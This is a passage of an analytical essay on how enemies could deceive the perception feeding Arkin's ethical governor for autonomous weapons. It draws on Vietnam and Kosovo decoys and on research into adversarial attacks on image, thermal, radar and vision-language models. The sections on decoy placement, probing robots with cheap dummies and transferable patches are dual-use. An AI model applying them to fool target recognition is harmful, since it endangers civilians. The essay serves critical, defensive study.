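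In the original demonstration, the attack put a taxi at risk but had a good chance of destroying several enemy vehicles. Here the risk to the taxi is the same, but the attack would destroy only decoys, so there is no military gain. The software cannot account for this difference because it does not weigh the risk to the taxi against the expected gain from this attack. It uses the grade that people gave to targets in the area before the mission, on the assumption that anything that looked like a convoy would be one.

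In the vehicle example, with its purely illustrative numbers, the robot makes 97 attacks to strike at 95 real targets when there are no decoys, or about one attack per target. With 300 decoys, it makes 367 attacks to strike at the same 95 targets, or nearly four per target. If every attack endangers one taxi, the number of taxis at risk for each real target also rises almost fourfold, even though each attack on its own stays within the limit for necessity 2.

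This happens partly because the governor discards λ after the threshold test. A commander who thought a convoy had only a 26 per cent chance of being real could cut the expected gain to about a quarter, and might decide that it no longer justified the danger to the taxi. But keeping λ for the later steps would not be enough here, because λ is still 98 per cent.

The enemy also chooses where to put a decoy. A real convoy has to follow a road that leads somewhere useful, and its commander may prefer to stay away from his own side's apartment buildings. A decoy doesn't have to get anywhere, so an enemy who wanted civilian casualties could place it where an attack would endanger as many people as the table allows, though he would have to guess the limit. In the original mission, the taxi was there by chance.

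In this version, the governor still keeps the blast away from the hospital and the apartment building, which the aggressive controller would not have done alone. Its rules about the surroundings still work when the target is fake, if perception has recognised the surroundings correctly.

### Missing evidence

An enemy can also deceive a robot by hiding something, and the governor may treat a missing fact differently depending on which part of the test it belongs to. By default, the governor does not permit firing without an active obligation, but this default does not necessarily cover prohibitions. A prohibition blocks an attack when it evaluates as true, which may happen only if the governor has received evidence for it.

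The 2009 paper does not state how the governor evaluates a rule when evidence is missing, so what follows is an inference from the printed algorithm. Many rule-based programs treat any statement they cannot find as false. Arkin and his colleagues wrote their interpreter in the programming language Lisp, where a search that finds nothing usually returns the same value as "false". This makes the reading plausible but does not prove it. On that reading, missing facts have these effects:

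| Missing fact | Effect on the test | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The target is discriminated | The threshold test fails | The robot spares an enemy |
| The target is a convoy that the robot must attack | No obligation is true | The robot spares an enemy |
| A hospital is close to the target | The hospital prohibition stays false | The robot attacks beside a hospital |
| There are people in a nearby building | The damage estimate leaves them out | The robot uses too large a weapon |

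The default therefore prevents an attack when the robot knows too little about the target, but can allow one when it knows too little about the surroundings. A robot that clearly sees a convoy but overlooks a clinic next to it may still be permitted to fire.

The wording of a rule can change whether missing information stops an attack. One prohibition in the demonstrations forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries. The paper does not print the rule's logical form, but one of the assertions it lists is that the target is within a kill zone. If the rule reads "block the attack when the target is NOT within a kill zone", a missing location makes the rule true and stops the attack. If it reads "block the attack when the target is outside the kill zones", which means the same to a lawyer, a missing location leaves the rule false and the attack can continue.

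Thresholds raise a similar problem, because each class has its own τ and requiring more certainty doesn't always make the robot more cautious. A high τ for combatants stops it from attacking doubtful targets. But if hospitals or non-combatants must also reach a τ before the governor takes them into account, setting that τ high is reckless. A building with a 60 per cent chance of being a hospital would fail a threshold of 0.9, and the prohibition on attacking it might never apply.

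Maps and outside intelligence reduce the danger. If planners have recorded a permanent hospital, the governor can block a strike on it even when smoke hides it from the drone. The uneven default matters more for things nobody has recorded, such as a clinic that opened in a school last week, a family in a cellar or a moving ambulance.

Haze will sometimes hide such a clinic, but it will also hide some empty buildings. A deceiver who wanted an atrocity could look for a place where the robot cannot see the people and plant a decoy target there. Both the decoy and the concealment would have to work, because the decoy satisfies the conditions that require evidence, while the concealment keeps the victims from triggering the prohibitions or being counted in the damage estimate.

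The published description does not specify whether the robot may attack when evidence is missing. The authors may have added a rule, in the code or in a constraint they did not print, that blocks an attack until the robot has searched the surroundings. The demonstrations do not settle the question either, because perception had already found the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi before the governor ran.

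### Rules that an enemy can learn

An enemy needs to know which labels lead to which results to exploit any of this, and much of that information is public. The governor's permanent prohibitions come from the laws of war, which an enemy can read to learn that hospitals, churches and wounded soldiers are worth imitating. He does not need a copy of the software or an understanding of how its classifier works, although either would help, especially if he wanted to use alterations too slight for a person to notice.

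Rules of engagement are usually secret, but an enemy can infer some of them from what the robots do. If soldiers gather in a cemetery several times and a drone passes over without attacking, they will suspect that cemeteries are safe. If drones repeatedly attack groups of three lorries and ignore single ones, the enemy learns what a decoy convoy should look like. The enemy can also test these guesses by putting out cheap decoys and seeing which ones the robots attack.

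Such tests are more informative because the governor is consistent. Given the same evidence and settings, it reaches the same decision every time, and so does every other robot with the same software. This is useful when the rules are right and the facts are true, because people can predict and audit the result. But an enemy who finds a decoy that works can use it against the whole fleet until somebody changes the recognition software or the rules.

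Requiring several conditions for an attack gives less protection against deception than it seems to. A deceiver can save a real convoy by making just one condition fail. To draw an attack, he needs the target to be discriminated, an obligation to be true, every prohibition to be false and a weapon to be available. But falsely labelling the thing on the road an enemy convoy can satisfy both of the first two conditions, and away from churches and hospitals the others will often hold without his help.

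The governor provides the second opinion that Arkin and his colleagues wanted on whether an attack follows the rules, but it relies on the same perception system as the controller for its facts. A false label that leads the controller to propose an attack therefore also reaches the governor. The planned connection to the military information network could have supplied different facts if someone had observed the convoy from elsewhere and had not also been deceived.

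A military can keep some of this secret from an enemy, such as the exact value of τ or the boundaries of a kill zone, but not the protections themselves. A hospital displays its emblem so that attackers will recognise it and hold their fire. This only works if everyone knows what the emblem looks like, including enemies who might paint it on an ammunition lorry.

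## Could the problem have been foreseen, and why was it set aside?

By 2006, when Arkin proposed his project to the Army, soldiers had been fooling electronic sensors for about forty years. Computer scientists had also begun publishing on classifiers whose inputs an opponent controls.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In late 1967 the US Air Force started listening for lorries on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to South Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the programme used some 20,000 sensors, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. A few, nicknamed "people sniffers", reacted to chemicals in sweat and urine. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers of the day worked out which sensor had gone off and where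 it was. Analysts then estimated where a convoy was heading, and bombers could sometimes arrive within five minutes. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each lorry precisely, so the aircraft bombed the whole zone.

People still made the decisions, but often from a machine's description of a road they couldn't see. Arkin's governor would be in a similar position.

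Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, routinely caused false alarms for the analysts. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees. Neither trick required any knowledge of electronics, because the vibration sensors reacted to anything heavy enough to shake the ground and the chemical sensors reacted to urine from any source.

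It is harder to establish how well this worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives no count of attacks on false signals. *Tales from the Ho Chi Minh Trail*, a personal website about the war, repeats stories of lorries driving in circles around the sensors to imitate a large convoy, but warns that the stories are unverified.

There is firmer evidence that North Vietnamese forces practised deception in general. *Combat Intelligence Lessons*, a declassified American paper from the war, reports the interrogation of a company commander who had changed sides in Laos. He said his army always encrypted its radio messages and spoke openly on the air only to deceive. *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance*, a paper by CIA analysts, describes dummy anti-aircraft guns in North Vietnam, probably made of small wooden frames with poles for barrels. The builders had partly camouflaged several, which made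 them look more like real guns that someone wanted to hide.

The results of the bombing are also in dispute. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 lorries in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the third. Senate staff pointed out that the last figure was far higher than the number of lorries American diplomats believed were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent. But Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of lorries North Vietnam had imported from its allies.

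None of these figures measures spoofing. They come from pilots' reports, and the gunships that did best against lorries mostly found their own targets. But Vietnam does show that an army with simple means will try to deceive a sensor once it learns what the sensor detects. The foreword to *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's own history of the campaign, warns that something that has "succeeded brilliantly in tests" may fail in combat against such an opponent.

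### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. Serbian forces in Kosovo hid their tanks and put out decoys. After the war a quarrel broke out over how much NATO had really hit, and several sides published counts. Rebecca Grant, who had worked on the campaign's analysis as a consultant to the Air Force, compared them in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000):

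| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Early press reports said decoys were a major reason so few Serbian tanks were damaged. *Nato dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers* (Evans, 1999) reported from Pristina that the campaign had damaged only 13 of the 300 Serbian tanks in Kosovo. *Newsweek* wrote that the bombs had destroyed "hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys" but did little damage to the armour (quoted in The Irish Times, *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*).

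NATO's investigators found far fewer decoys. They accepted a pilot's claim only if a second source, such as cockpit video or a satellite picture, supported it. By Grant's account they identified 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 per cent. For tanks and self-propelled guns, The Independent reported how they had sorted the 181 strikes that pilots had claimed:

| Finding | Strikes |
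|---|---|
| Wreck found on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Nine out of 181 is 5 per cent. This is a minimum, because it includes only the decoys that somebody later recognised. If every unconfirmed strike had also hit a decoy, the total would be 69, or 38 per cent. That is unlikely, since some of those bombs must have missed and others may have damaged tanks that the Serbs then took away.

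The 67 hits supported by several sources are less certain than they look. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, explains that a "successful strike" meant a weapon delivered on what appeared to be a valid target. Cockpit video and an overhead photograph could both show the same convincing dummy. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine also disputed the figure of 93. Its writer said that the investigators had made a case for only 77 tanks and had then reclassified 16 strikes, first logged as multiple hits, as separate kills.

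The RAND researchers concluded that the damage was "relatively modest", but decoys were only a small part of their explanation. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 per cent of the time. The Serbs hid vehicles under trees and in villages, and NATO's pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Under an arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks in 1999 and 1,016 a year later. The researchers did not treat this as proof, since the declarations might have been false and other causes could have changed the totals. Grant explained the missing wrecks by saying that the Serbs had about a hundred heavy transporters to carry them home. The RAND researchers thought the Serbs had few such vehicles, and noted that a team on the ground had found no drag marks.

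Haun, who flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft, wrote in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that he saw the decoys multiply as the war went on. The Serbs adapted so quickly that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. He also saw Serbian troops take civilian cars and drive them from village to village to expel the inhabitants. The troops had worked out that NATO's rules of engagement forbade pilots to attack these cars.

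The evidence from Kosovo therefore supports a narrower claim than the 1999 headlines did. Decoys drew some strikes away from real targets, but hiding probably protected more tanks, and nobody knows how many decoys were hit. Even so, the lesson about rules was clear seven years before Arkin's project began.

### Deception in Army doctrine

The Army, which funded the governor, also taught its officers to deceive. *The Ethics of Military Deception* (Mattox, 1998), a thesis written by an Army major, collects passages on deception from the Army's manuals. The 1993 edition of *Operations*, the Army's main field manual, treats surprise as a principle of war and deception as especially important to achieving it. A successful deceiver leads the enemy commander to unwittingly serve the deceiver's plan. A second manual, *Battlefield Deception*, calls the ability to deceive "vital to national security"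 and requires commanders to practise it in exercises.

Army doctrine also includes Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general. The principle is that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to give him a new one. The makers of a robot with orders to attack convoys have built in the equivalent of such a belief and written it down.

Mattox started from the fact that armies routinely deceive their enemies, and asked whether this could be moral at all when philosophers such as Augustine and Kant condemned every lie. An engineer designing a weapon for one of these armies could have guessed, without secret intelligence, that its enemies would also use deception.

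### Classifiers with an opponent

The best technical precedent came from spam filtering. A spam filter is a classifier, and spammers alter their messages until it accepts them. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a mathematical game in *Adversarial Classification*. They observed that nearly all data mining methods assume that the source of the data does not react to the program analysing it. They listed surveillance and counter-terrorism among the fields where this assumption is false.

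An ordinary filter estimates how often spam looks like the message in front of it. Dalvi and his colleagues estimated how often spam would look like that message after a sensible spammer had finished disguising it. If x′ is the message that arrives, then

P<sub>A</sub>(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every original message x that the spammer would turn into x′. The spammer makes a change only if getting through is worth more to him than the change costs. A message that lies just on the innocent side of the line becomes more suspicious under this formula, because that is where a cheap disguise would put it. In the team's experiments the filter did much better against such a spammer than an ordinary one. But the filter had to know the spammer's options and costs, and the game lasted only one round. A real spammer would study the new filter and change his disguise again.

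A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek added words typical of legitimate email to spam that two kinds of filter had blocked. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived could do it with 30. An enemy who puts out cheap decoys and watches which ones a drone attacks is running the same kind of test.

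In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted such attacks into types. Some attackers corrupt the examples a classifier learns from, while others only probe the trained classifier. Some want a harmful item to pass as harmless, such as a tank disguised as a bus. Others try to cause so many errors that the owner stops using the system, which a field full of decoys can do.

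A roboticist could easily have missed this work because it was about text and computer security. It did not show that anyone could fool a program that recognises vehicles from the air, and the well-known attacks on image-recognising neural networks came later. Spammers also mostly want a filter to ignore their messages, whereas someone who sets out a decoy wants it to be shot at. But the idea that matters for the governor, that a classifier may be less accurate than measured once an opponent reacts to it, was in print by the year Arkin started.

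### Deception in Arkin's own laboratory

The hide-and-seek robots that Arkin and Alan Wagner described in 2010 came too late to influence the governor, but the two projects shared staff. In his final report to the Army, Arkin listed Wagner as one of three graduate students the grant had supported half-time.

The hide-and-seek work was mainly about the deceiving robot. Wagner and Arkin used interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that describes a situation by what each party gains or loses from each combination of choices. Their program used it to decide whether deception was worthwhile, which it is only if the two parties' interests conflict and the deceiver's outcome depends on what the other does. The program then chose the false signal most likely to send the seeker to the wrong place. The seeker was also a robot, but the experiment measured how often the hider succeeded,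 and the researchers were not trying to make the seeker harder to fool.

Later work in the laboratory also studied the robot as the deceiver. In 2012 Jaeeun Shim and Arkin built a robot that protected its stores as some squirrels do, by visiting empty hiding places when a competitor was nearby.

The laboratory came closest to the opposite problem, that of a robot being deceived, in its research on trust. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, treats trust and deception as two sides of one decision, in which the robot has to work out when to trust a human and when to deceive one. A robot that can decide not to trust somebody has the beginnings of a defence. But this research was about relying on a partner's behaviour, and the article keeps it separate from the governor. The part on the governor still refers only to the fog of war, though it admits that accurate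 discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

### Why the enemy dropped out of the design

Arkin explained why he expected robots' perception to improve, but not why he said so little about enemies who would interfere with it. The causes have to be inferred from how he set up the work, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The documents show that perception was outside the project. Arkin reported two objectives to the Army, an opinion survey and an ethical code, and neither dealt with it. The grant paid for a tenth of his time, three half-time graduate students and part of one undergraduate, which was too little for a serious programme on recognising targets.

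The claim that the small budget also caused the silence about deception is a weak inference. In a simulation, the experimenter decides what the perception system outputs, so the team could have run the convoy mission a third time, with dummy vehicles labelled as an enemy convoy, in perhaps a few days. Arkin also had contact with people who knew about sensors. The 26 talks listed in his report include a plenary lecture at a conference on combining data from several sensors and a talk at the Navy's research centre in Dahlgren, where Canning worked.

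A better explanation is that Arkin was worried about a different danger. In his 2007 report he relied heavily on a survey that the Army Surgeon General's office had carried out in 2006 among more than 1,700 American soldiers and Marines in Iraq. These were some of the results:

| Survey finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
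| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Some may not have admitted it, so the true rates may be higher.

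These are failures of will and judgement in people who often knew they were dealing with civilians. A robot that applies the rules without anger is a sensible answer to such failures. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the military trains its troops to follow the laws of war and that its robots must follow them too. He thought commanders also cared about war-crimes charges, their soldiers' morale and the hostility of local people.

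Engineers who expect an attack normally write a threat model, a statement of who may attack a system, by what means and to what end. Arkin's 2009 paper has no explicit threat model, but its safeguards suggest whom he had in mind. The governor checks a controller that may be too aggressive. The two-key permission for changing the standing rules and the second signature for an override restrain the robot's operators. These precautions guard against mistakes or misconduct on the robot's own side, and none is aimed at an enemy who tampers with what the robot sees. Arkin's focus on his own side may have led him to overlook that enemy, an inference that fits the design closely.

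Arkin's confidence in networked sensing is well documented, and he and his colleagues expressed it again in the later overview. If he believed that another sensor would expose a trick, he had less reason to worry about tricks, though he did not explicitly draw that conclusion.

The record of such networks before 2006 was mixed. On 8 April 1999 the crew of a radar aircraft told Haun about a convoy of 50 vehicles near Pristina, and when he flew there he saw a column of refugees. The radar had detected the vehicles correctly but couldn't show who was in them. The crew then told him that a Predator drone had spotted two armoured carriers and a tank. This led him to a real military convoy, and eleven years later villagers confirmed his account of the attack. More sources can clearly help, but nobody had arranged those refugees to look like an army, so his experience is little evidence of how a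 network would perform under deliberate attack.

The conventions of machine ethics, the small field that tries to build ethical principles into computers, probably mattered too, because its programs usually started from a finished description of a situation. In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented MedEthEx, which advised on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The user answers questions about the case, and the program scores each option by how far it satisfies or violates the duties to do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy. It has learned how to weigh these scores from cases that ethicists have already judged. If a relative lied about whether the patient understood the choice, the scores would be wrong, but the program would still weigh them as it had learned to.

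The same year, Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to judge short descriptions of one person killing another or letting him die. Each description stated the motive and the consequences, such as self-defence or the rescue of many innocent people, so the task did not include checking whether they were true.

Two systems are a small sample, but they suggest that Arkin was following the custom of his field. Arkin and colleagues described the governor's method as a variant of "action-based machine ethics" and cited the Andersons' work for it. The custom does less damage in a hospital, where patients and staff usually want the adviser to have the facts right. Arkin kept it unchanged for war, where the enemy has strong reason to deceive the system. Opponents of autonomous weapons also paid little attention to deception at first. They mostly argued that machines could not reliably tell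 a civilian from a fighter even when nobody was trying to confuse them.

The last explanation is that target recognition was other researchers' job. Automatic target recognition had been a field of military research for decades, with its own conferences and an abbreviation, CC&D, for camouflage, concealment and deception. Some of the work was public, including a large set of radar images of military vehicles that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the 1990s and that university researchers still use. But militaries keep secret much of what they know about how real systems perform, especially against real countermeasures. A university roboticist could reasonably assume that specialists were working on the problem and that he would not be allowed to see all their results. There is no direct evidence that Arkin reasoned this way.

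Even if he did, his design gave those specialists no way to pass on a warning. An expert who thought a convoy looked exactly right but might well be a dummy could only lower λ, and the governor would then treat the suspected trick like a blurred picture.

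## How easily are machines that recognise targets fooled?

The decoy example's assumption that the classifier accepts 90 per cent of an enemy's dummies was a guess. Since 2013 researchers have measured how often recognition software fails when somebody tries to mislead it, mostly using altered pictures and printed patterns, and rarely military equipment. Armies have used many real dummies in the war in Ukraine, but there are few reliable counts of what they achieved.

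### How a classifier arrives at a label

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A trained classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using weights learned from labelled examples. For each example, a training program compares the classifier's answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the correct answer scores higher next time. No engineer writes down what a tank looks like, so the finished weights may separate the training pictures of tanks from the others by a texture or a bit of background that a person would ignore.

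The last layer gives each class a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into a confidence. With only two classes, tank and bus, let s be the tank's score minus the bus's score. Then

confidence in "tank" = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

When s is 3, the classifier labels the picture a tank with 95 per cent confidence. A robot with Arkin's governor would use a number like this as λ, perhaps after engineers had calibrated it on test pictures.

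Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why tiny changes to a picture can move s a long way. Suppose, to keep things simple, that s is a weighted sum of n pixel values and that every weight has the same size, w. If noise moves each pixel up or down at random by a small amount ε, most of the changes cancel, and s shifts by roughly ε·w·√n. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel in whichever direction lowers s. Nothing cancels then, and the shift is

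Δs = ε·w·n.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each weight has size 0.01, and each pixel changes by 6 per cent of the full brightness range. Random noise of this size shifts the weighted sum s by about 0.06 and leaves the confidence at 95 per cent. Changes of the same size chosen to lower s shift it by 6, from 3 to −3, and the classifier labels the picture a bus with 95 per cent confidence. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes enough like one for the method to work.

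Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. In the sum above, the attacker's changes are a hundred times as effective as noise of the same strength, so a classifier can pass every test on noisy pictures and still be easy to fool deliberately.

### The turtle and the stop sign

Szegedy and other colleagues had described the effect in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). Changes too small for a person to notice made a network mislabel pictures, and many of the altered pictures misled networks with a different design or training data. In an example from the 2014 paper, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 58 per cent confidence and, after a faint alteration, "gibbon" with 99 per cent confidence.

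These researchers edited image files, which an enemy on the ground cannot normally reach. A physical object has to fool the camera from different distances and angles and in changing light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Anish Athalye and colleagues achieved this with a 3D-printed turtle. They computed a pattern for its shell that would make a widely used image classifier label it a rifle. In photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 per cent of the time and a turtle 2 per cent. This is the most dangerous kind of error for a governor, because a harmless object is labelled a weapon. But the researchers had complete knowledge of the classifier, and the pictures contained no other prominent objects.

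Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves to recognise American road signs, and no car acted on its output. However, when DARPA (2019) announced a programme against such attacks, it described the classifier as software "used by a self-driving car".

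Later tests of the stop sign had mixed results. Jiajun Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that two standard object detectors, which have to find a sign in a scene before they label it, still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt's group then designed new stickers for one of those detectors, which missed the sign in about 85 per cent of frames indoors and a little over 60 per cent outdoors. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tried published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic papers had suggested, partly because many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so the attack has to work in every frame.

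### Printed patterns on car roofs

The published experiments closest to a drone's view of a target use civilian cars. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for cameras that look down on traffic. Most of them work at Georgia Tech, where Arkin built the governor. They had 843 pictures of one side street from a fixed camera and kept 63 for testing. The detector, YOLOv3, draws a box around each car and gives the box a confidence between 0 and 1. A box below 0.50 normally doesn't count as a detection, so this threshold serves the same purpose as Arkin's τ.

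The attacker's aim was to hide a car with a patterned sheet on its roof. These are the average confidences for the cars:

| Detector | No pattern | Digital pattern made for the original detector | Digital pattern made for this detector | Printed pattern made for the original detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Retrained on pictures of the street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
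| Retrained with the new defence | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Without the defence, the printed sheet lowered the detector's average confidence in the car from almost certain to below the limit. The new defence, which trained the detector on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars, kept the average well above 0.50. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack to find its strongest form, the defended detector's average fell to 0.48. None of the existing defences they compared scored above 0.30 against a pattern designed for the retrained detector.

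They repeated the digital test with 541 pictures from a drone flying over a car park. The original detector's average confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.04, while the defended detector's fell from 0.90 to 0.71 when the attacker knew the defence. However, the defence lowered confidence on pictures with motion blur and no pattern, where the defended detector averaged 0.65 and the one that was only retrained averaged 0.95.

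Any sheet on a roof hides some of the car, so these drops may overstate what the design of the pattern contributes. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, included a random pattern as a control. They scored the same type of detector by mean average precision, which rewards finding the cars without raising false alarms:

| Position of the pattern | No pattern | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
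|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Around the car | 56% | 27% | 7% |
| On both sides of the car | 56% | 40% | 11% |

Woo and Lee concluded that the designed patterns caused most of the damage. Their precision figures for the roof suggest otherwise, since the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. The average loss of confidence per car supports their conclusion better, at 73 per cent for the designed roof pattern and 29 per cent for the random one. The attacker in this test knew everything about the detector, and the team pasted the patterns into the pictures digitally.

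They also reprint figures from an earlier experiment with printed patterns, filmed from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. On the street, the roof patterns reduced the detector's confidence to between a fifth and a third of its usual level. In the car park, one of them reduced it only to three-quarters.

These tests were very different from an attack on an armoured column. The cars stood or drove in full view of a camera tens of metres away, under a clean sheet of about one square metre. From several kilometres the same sheet would fill only a few pixels, and mud or a fold could spoil the design. All the patterns were also meant to hide a vehicle, which an army can do with nets and trees. Hiding vehicles this way protects the enemy's equipment but does not by itself endanger civilians.

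### How much an attacker has to know

An army will not publish the software in its drones, so an enemy would usually have to design a pattern on some other model and hope that it also fools the drone. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this works well between related models. Their retrained detector had started from the original one, and retraining did not remove the weakness it inherited. A pattern made for the original reduced the retrained detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36.

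The same pattern was much less effective against YOLOv11n, a smaller detector with a newer design. After ordinary retraining, that detector averaged 0.66 on clean pictures and 0.55 with the pattern, which still counts as a detection. With the new defence, it stayed at 0.68. A military that adapts a freely available model therefore gives its enemy a good copy to practise on, while using a separate design offers some protection. However, this evidence comes from one comparison on one street, and an enemy could also capture a drone.

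Attackers can also design one object against several defences. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes a printed shirt and trousers meant to stop person detectors from finding the wearer. It reports physical tests against a range of defended detectors, with results averaged over only two wearers.

### Heat cameras and radar

Military drones often carry thermal cameras, and a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may be invisible to them. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that attacks based on visible texture do not carry over directly, because hot or cold materials can't reproduce them. Attackers have therefore built objects to fool thermal cameras, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists boards of small bulbs, insulating clothes and materials that give off heat unevenly.

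Heat spreads and drifts, which blurs fine patterns. *AdvDyn* (2026) lists this among the basic obstacles to earlier thermal attacks outside the laboratory, and proposes a patch that adapts to its surroundings. Most of this research concerns pedestrians, so it provides little evidence about a hot engine under a camouflage net.

Radar researchers do use military targets, mainly those in DARPA's image collection from the 1990s. Imaging radar builds a picture from echoes, and metal reflectors near a vehicle add false echoes. In a simulation, *SAIPAS* (2025) used four reflectors to make a recognition network misidentify its target 69.1 per cent of the time as the viewing angle changed. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, and the attack was not tested by flying a radar over a real vehicle with reflectors beside it.

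*SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that some radar classifiers look robust to such attacks because they rely on the background more than on the target. The researchers call this "negative robustness". Changing the vehicle's echo has little effect on the label these classifiers give, but they may fail when a tank stands somewhere unfamiliar.

### How well the defences hold

RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples. Its best-known test uses small pictures from ten everyday categories, such as dogs and ships. An attacking program with knowledge of the classifier may change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels.

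| Classifier | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Best defence in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 hardened models from the league table, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. Hardened models have improved, but after a decade of research the best of them still mislabelled about a quarter of these simple pictures under attack. Four earlier published defences in the 2020 table turned out to get fewer than 2 per cent of the attacked pictures right, and one of the four got none right.

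Scores are lower on more realistic images. Bunzel reports that 30 hardened models for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, averaged 73 per cent correct on untouched pictures and 47 per cent under attack. The same network designs without hardening did about 8.5 points better on untouched pictures. Weapon makers who used hardening would have to accept more mistakes in normal use, some of them about civilians, in return for fewer under attack.

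A model's good rank may also depend on which attack the test used. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the league table against several mathematically different kinds of change and found failures that the standard test had missed.

Hardening a classifier helps little against decoys. It trains the classifier to keep the label "tank" when someone adds a misleading pattern to a tank. But a good dummy looks like a tank, so a classifier that classifies appearance correctly will still label it "tank".

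### Models that combine pictures and language

Large vision-language models learn from huge numbers of pictures with text and can describe a whole scene. Such a model might notice that a decoy tank has left no tracks in the mud, but its broad training does not make it immune to simpler tricks. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2021 that CLIP, an early model of this type, labelled an apple an iPod when a handwritten note reading "iPod" was attached to it, a mistake that a classifier unable to read would not make.

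Later models have also failed against computed changes. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues, in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), altered images using freely available models, then showed them to commercial models whose workings they did not know. In more than 90 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, all made by OpenAI, the model described content the attackers had chosen. The attacks transferred between models far better than the one tried on the two car detectors. But the attackers edited image files directly, so their changes did not have to work when seen through a camera, and newer models have since replaced all three. The experiment shows that size and general knowledge did not protect those models, though it did not test how current ones would judge a dummy tank.

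### What DARPA has tested

One of DARPA's field tests suggests that people may be able to fool a machine without using mathematics. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, heard about the test from an agency official and describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed as a fir tree, and all eight succeeded. This was one exercise with a hastily trained system, but to fool it the Marines needed to know only what it had been trained on.

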